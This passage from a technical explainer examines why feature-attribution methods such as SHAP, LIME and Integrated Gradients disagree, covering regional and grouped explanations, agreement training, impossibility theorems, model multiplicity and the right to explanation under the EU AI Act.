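| X₁, added first | 0 | 6 (where X₂ = 1) |
| X₁, SHAP | 3 | 6 (where X₂ = 1) |
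| X₁, added last | 6 | 6 (where X₂ = 1) |
| X₄, marginal averaging | 4 | 2 (where X₃ = 1) |
| X₄, conditional averaging | 4.96 | 2 (where X₃ = 1) |

The methods agree, but they now compare the input only with others in its region. X₄'s attribution drops to 2 because X₄ averages 1 in the region where X₃ = 1. The split on X₂ lowers X₂'s SHAP attribution from 3 to 0, since every input in the region has the same X₂ value. If a bank split its applicants by employment status, the explanations would attribute nothing to employment status, even if it strongly affected the decision. Users would have to read the definition of the region as part of the explanation.

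GRANITE finds the regions with a decision tree. At each step it tries splits on every feature and keeps the split that most reduces the gap between two chosen methods. It builds on *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (2024), in which Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues reduced interactions locally.

Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on hourly bicycle rentals, with ten features describing the time and the weather. They measured conflict from interactions by comparing each record's curve, which shows how its prediction changes as one feature varies, with the average of these curves over all records. For conflict from dependence, they compared the curves produced by marginal and conditional averaging. The table shows how much of the original disagreement remained on test data after one, two and three levels of splits, which produce at most two, four and eight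 regions.

| Source of conflict and model | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions, boosted trees | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Interactions, neural network | 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Interactions, random forest | 30% | 11% | 4% |
| Dependence, boosted trees | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Dependence, neural network | 37% | 15% | 11% |
| Dependence, random forest | 37% | 18% | 16% |

These are large reductions from a few readable splits, but the bicycle rental data suit the method. Much of the conflict came from one yes-or-no feature, whether the day is a working day. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that effects that change smoothly may need many regions, making the result harder to interpret. The percentages also describe conflicts between curves, not between the pairs of methods that practitioners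 compare, such as LIME and KernelSHAP.

GRANITE does not address conflicts with gradients. Its definition of disagreement covers only differences in how methods fill in absent features or divide interactions among features, and a gradient does neither. The function 3x₁ + x₂ has no interaction to remove, yet the gradient and SHAP rank its features in opposite orders. The sign conflict over x₃ in the first worked example also falls outside the definition, because it comes from the model's curved response to a single feature.

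### Grouping features that interact

Another way to remove an interaction between features is to treat them as one feature. Laberge and Ahmad (2026), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, study explanations that give one attribution to each group of features, such as a patch of pixels. They prove that interactions between groups cause the conflicts among the methods they cover, which include SHAP, LIME, Occlusion and Integrated Gradients, and also the conflicts among faithfulness metrics. Without these interactions, a single explanation is optimal on every such metric. They also show how to choose groups that reduce disagreement on tabular data and images.

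In the first worked example, x₁ and x₂ interact. If they form one group, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all assign 3 to the pair and 3 to x₃, but the explanation no longer shows how much x₁ and x₂ each contributed. A single group containing every feature would produce perfect agreement but would not show which features mattered.

### Training a model so that its explanations agree

GRANITE and feature grouping leave the model alone. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, had earlier taken the more drastic step of changing it. They trained neural networks both to predict accurately and to have similar gradient and Integrated Gradients explanations. With the sign arranged so that a lower loss means more agreement, their loss function is:

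loss = (1 − λ) × prediction loss − λ × [μ × Spearman + (1 − μ) × Pearson]

Pearson correlation uses the attribution values, not their ranks. The parameter λ controls how much agreement counts relative to accuracy, and μ divides the weight between the two correlations.

On Californian housing data, with λ = 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients rose from 87 to 96 per cent. SmoothGrad and LIME were not used in the training, but agreement between them also rose, from 56 per cent (chance is 50) to 79 per cent. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on an electricity dataset. The networks remained more accurate than a linear model on all three datasets in the study.

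The training also made the networks more nearly linear, but this does not appear to explain the gain. When Schwarzschild and colleagues made networks similarly linear with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, agreement hardly improved.

### Agreement is not correctness

The main objection to seeking agreement is that methods can agree and still mislead. For the model sin(πx) at x = 1, with a baseline of zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion and Integrated Gradients all give x an attribution of 0, even though the model's output depends on x.

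Schwarzschild and colleagues accept that agreement does not in itself make a model more interpretable, but they value it as a sanity check that makes the choice of method matter less. To test whether their training had merely made explanations uninformative, they added random features with no predictive value. LIME placed at least one of these in its top five for 11.8 per cent of the electricity predictions when the model was trained without the agreement term, and for 9.1 per cent when it was trained with it. This is good evidence that the explanations had not become arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the methods ranked the useful features correctly.

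Retraining also changes the model being explained. This is acceptable if a bank uses the retrained model, since the explanations then describe the model that makes its decisions. However, it does not help an applicant whom the old model rejected, because explanations of the new model may not apply to the old one.

### Checking whether two methods measure the same thing

Sarpong and Commey propose settling what each method measures before treating a difference as a conflict. They recommend four steps:

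1. Check that both methods explain the same output, such as a probability or a raw score, and use the same units of input, such as pixels or patches.
2. Compare their baselines and how they treat absent features.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by running it with more samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods match on the first three points.

Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. Each study would state the model and output, what counts as a feature, the baseline, how the method treats absent features, and the path or sampling method. It would also report which mathematical properties the method satisfies, its approximation error, whether the explanation changes when the model's weights are randomised, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and any known weaknesses in that setting.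 In an illustrative report on a credit model, they warn readers that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the treatment of absent features could affect the result.

Such reports would make many conflicts easier to diagnose. In the linear example, they would show that the gradient measures change per unit while SHAP measures the difference from zero. But few conflicts could count as disagreements under the four steps, because two methods that match on every choice will usually compute the same quantity. The data scientist whose two explanations disagreed about bankruptcy might learn that the explanations measured different things, but would still have to decide which was relevant to the loan.

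## The view that explanations of complex models tell too little

Choosing between conflicting explanations matters little if none of them supports the conclusions people draw. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged developers to use models that people can read directly for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining black-box models after the fact. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) recounts her objection that post hoc explanations can be "misleading and often wrong". Later work has put the objection in a mathematical form that applies even when a method computes its attributions perfectly.

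### What an attribution reveals about changing a feature

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. A loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital wants to know whether its model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than guessing at such questions. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

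- **Completeness:** the attributions sum to f(x) − E[f(X)], the output for the input minus the average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

In such a sum, a feature's attribution must therefore equal its function's value at the input minus the function's average over the baseline. This difference does not determine the function's slope at the input. In the first worked example, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give x₃ an attribution of 3 for the term 4x₃ − x₃². If the term were x₃, the attribution would also be 3, so the attribution alone does not show which model produced it. Yet a slight increase in x₃ lowers the output in the first case and raises it in the second.

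The attribution can also change when the model's response to small changes in x₃ does not. If the curve stays the same near x₃ = 3 but changes shape farther from that point, so that its height at the baseline is 10 instead of 0, the attribution becomes −7.

Bilodeau and colleagues extend this construction to any attribution and any local behaviour. They take two rival hypotheses about how the output responds when one feature moves by up to δ in either direction, for example that it rises or that it falls. For each hypothesis, they build a model that follows it within this range and bends outside the range until the attribution reaches a chosen value. The two models get the same attribution, so any rule based on the attribution gives the same answer for both. It follows that:

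specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the lowest probability that the rule accepts the first hypothesis, taken over all models that fit that hypothesis. Sensitivity is the lowest probability that the rule rejects the first hypothesis, taken over all models that fit the second. A coin flip scores 0.5 on each, which already reaches the limit.

The construction needs a baseline that extends beyond the range in question, as an all-zero input or a set of training examples usually does. It also needs a model type flexible enough to bend there, such as an ordinary neural network. Narrowing the range does not help, because the model's behaviour outside it still affects the attribution. The plain gradient, however, does show whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. Han and colleagues' no free lunch theorem guarantees failure only in some neighbourhood, which may not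 be the one the user asks about, so this result is more damaging.

None of this proves that methods must disagree. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both assign 3 to x₃, and neither shows the direction of the slope. Both methods also satisfy completeness and linearity, so the two properties are compatible, although *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes the theorem as a proof that they cannot coexist.

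Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a study of cancer trials that inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. This inference can fail, because a criterion that raises the measure by 1 in some combinations of criteria and lowers it by 1 in others can also have a Shapley value of zero. The theorem does not directly cover this case, since its proof needs features that take more than a few values, and a criterion is either in force or not.

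### Tests on eight datasets

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce the models used in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested neural networks on five tabular datasets, including ones on credit approvals and the origins of wines, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks for each dataset and explained each network's predictions on 20 test examples. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction and recorded the output. For images, they did this with a sample of ten pixels.

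They checked whether the attributions could predict if raising a feature gave a higher output than lowering it, and if the output varied more with that feature than with 80 per cent of features.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The questions concerned small changes to the input, which favoured the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME because they examine the input's immediate surroundings. LIME did so here because Bilodeau and colleagues ran a version similar to C-LIME. The image tests were harsh because a single pixel rarely matters much. The tabular results are harder to dismiss, although the networks were small.

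Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often the sign of an attribution would mislead in a very simple family of models, axⁿ − x at the input x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They put the figure between 25 and 50 per cent, but the figure depends on the baseline more than they state. With n = 2 and baseline values that average 0 and whose squares average 0.6, the sign is wrong for 30 per cent of the models. With a single baseline of 0.8, which also meets their stated condition, it is wrong for only 2 per cent, because a baseline close to the input makes the attribution behave more like a slope.

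### When an explanation narrows down the model

Günther and colleagues ask more broadly whether users learn anything new about the model from an explanation. They start with the set of all functions that the model could be, given what the user knows. Seeing the prediction for an input x₀ leaves only the functions that give the same output at x₀, and seeing the explanation then leaves only those that also have the same explanation. They call the explanation *informative* if this last step makes the set less complex.

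They measure complexity by how well the functions in a set F can fit random labels:

Rₙ(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Here x₁ to xₙ are random inputs, and each label σᵢ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. A set that can fit almost any labels scores high, and a set with only one function scores 0. This is a higher standard than faithfulness, because an explanation that repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful but leaves the set of possible functions unchanged.

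If the user knows that the model is linear, a gradient is highly informative, because the output and slopes at one point determine the whole function. But it is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1. Any such function that fits the random labels can be bent around x₀ until its gradient there matches the explanation, and it will fit the labels as well as before if the bent area is too small to include any of the random inputs. Knowing that the model stays very close to a straight line does not help either, because small, steep ripples can give it any slope at x₀.

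SHAP uses model outputs much further from x₀, so the same approach does not work. Günther and colleagues instead use decision trees of unlimited depth. SHAP values at x₀ depend only on the tree's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. A deep enough tree can put each random input in a region so small that no input in it shares a feature value with x₀. The tree can then fit the labels without changing the SHAP values.

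They find the same pattern for two other types of explanation. An *anchor* is a rule, such as "income below 20,000 and two missed payments", and the model gives the same decision to most inputs that meet it. A *counterfactual* is a changed version of an input that gets a different decision.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function with bounded outputs | Slopes are limited and change gradually |
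| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has limited depth |
| Counterfactual | A decision tree of any depth, or any differentiable function with bounded outputs | The tree has limited depth |

Explanations that hold across a whole region of inputs can be informative even for very flexible models. An anchor without exceptions is informative for decision trees of any depth, and so is a counterfactual with a guarantee that no closer input would change the decision. The search methods used in practice do not provide that guarantee.

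A gradient can also come with a guarantee that gradients at any two points within a distance r of the input differ by at most δ times the distance between the points. This guarantee makes the gradient informative for all differentiable functions with limited slopes, which it is not on its own. GRANITE's regions also cover more than a single input, because where features do not interact, one curve per feature describes how the prediction changes throughout the region.

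### What users can still learn

An explanation can be correct and still fail Günther and colleagues' definition of "informative". In a model that adds up one deep tree per feature, SHAP gives the exact difference between each feature's contribution and that feature's average contribution. They still count SHAP as uninformative here, because a feature's contribution at one value does not restrict its tree at other values. Yet a user who only wants a breakdown of a single score gets a correct one. Günther and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that explanation methods examine the model at other inputs anyway, so judging an explanation in isolation makes little sense. That is a good reason to test methods across many inputs, but the breakdown is still correct.

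The definition can also be lenient. Under it, any limit on a tree's depth, even 1,000 levels, makes SHAP informative if n is large enough, although the drop in complexity could be tiny. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet measure how much information an explanation carries, so their theorems do not show how much a bank can learn from SHAP about a typical credit model.

Knowledge of the model can also make an attribution useful. If a user knows that x₃ has a linear effect, they can infer from an attribution of 3 at a distance of 3 from the baseline that the slope is 1. Developers can sometimes supply such knowledge by limiting a model's depth or how sharply its output can change. This is somewhat closer to Rudin's position, since it makes the explanation useful by simplifying the model.

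Often the easiest solution is to ask the model directly. Raising x₃ from 3 to 3.1 in the worked example and running the model again shows that the output falls by 0.21, which settles the question that SHAP left open. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach once the user has defined the question precisely. To find out whether a model uses a feature, for instance, they try n random values of it within a range of width δ and see whether the output changes. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, the probability of detecting an effect of size ε is at least:

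1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a 92 per cent probability of detection, and the test never raises a false alarm. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 queries. Applicants cannot usually run a bank's model themselves, so they would depend on the bank to run the queries.

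### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Even a perfect explanation describes only one model, and another model with similar accuracy may reach the same decision in a different way. The same explanation method can then give conflicting explanations because the models differ. For example, the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ give the same output whenever the two features are equal. At the input (2, 2), with a zero baseline, SHAP gives (2, 0) for the first and (0, 2) for the second. Both explanations are correct, and specifying the baseline or the question more carefully will not make them agree.

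Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured such conflicts with SHAP on 24 datasets. The study used five types of model (logistic regression and four types of tree ensemble), with average accuracies between 79 and 83 per cent. It compared explanations only for test cases that all five models put in the same class, on average 68 per cent of cases. In 35.4 per cent of comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' attributions was below 0.5.

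Thackshanaramana also reports that, across 20 of the datasets, 76.8 per cent of pairs with matching predictions differed in at least one of their top three features. A swap between third and fourth place is enough to count as a difference, so the disagreement is less serious than it sounds. Two random top-three lists drawn from seven features would differ 97 per cent of the time. Only 8.0 per cent of the pairs had no top-three feature in common. Models that predict the same class can also give different scores. One may rate a defendant as barely high risk and another as almost certainly high risk.

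Conflicts were more common between different types of model. The average rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and logistic regression, which cannot represent interactions unless a developer adds them. For COMPAS defendants rated high risk by both XGBoost (one of the tree ensembles) and logistic regression, the main factor was prior convictions with XGBoost and age with logistic regression.

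Thackshanaramana argues that the type of model causes the gap, not randomness in training. The evidence is that two XGBoost models trained with different random seeds had identical explanations. However, XGBoost barely uses the seed at its default settings, so the two models were probably the same. For two neural networks, the rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5 in 34.4 per cent of comparisons, so models of the same type can have conflicting explanations.

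Caraker and colleagues proved a related result about correlated features and checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. Their result concerns rankings of features by importance to a model as a whole, not to a single prediction. Suppose that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated, and that training can produce one model that relies more on income and another that relies more on the ratio. A single ranking that puts either feature above the other is wrong for one of the models. No ranking can therefore be faithful to every model, stay the same after retraining and order every pair of features.

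The proof is a few lines long because it assumes that such models exist. Caraker and colleagues argue that common training methods produce them when features are correlated. If the two features are interchangeable, each order is equally likely, so two training runs disagree half the time. They found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

One remedy is to average SHAP importance over many trained models, typically 25 or more, and to report a tie between two features when the models do not consistently rank one above the other. The average helps a researcher who wants to know which features tend to matter, but it is less useful to a rejected applicant because it may not describe the model that made the decision.

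### The right to an explanation in EU law

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which includes credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation.

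It is not entirely clear when people can start to use this right. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national oversight. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the amendment moved the requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 but left the Act's general starting date at 2 August 2026. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026.

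Two other provisions may delay the practical effect of Article 86. The postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Article 111 also exempts most high-risk systems already in use when the Chapter III rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. On a literal reading, a bank with a credit model from before December 2027 might owe no explanation until it significantly redesigns the model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

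Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local post hoc methods could be appropriate under the Act. Their argument is mathematical, not a legal ruling, and the text of Article 86 does not require attributions. A bank can describe the system's role by saying, for example, that a score below a threshold led to automatic rejection. If it uses SHAP to identify the main elements of the decision, it should state the baseline and should not present the attributions as advice on what to change. To give such advice, it can run the model on an altered application and report whether the outcome changes.
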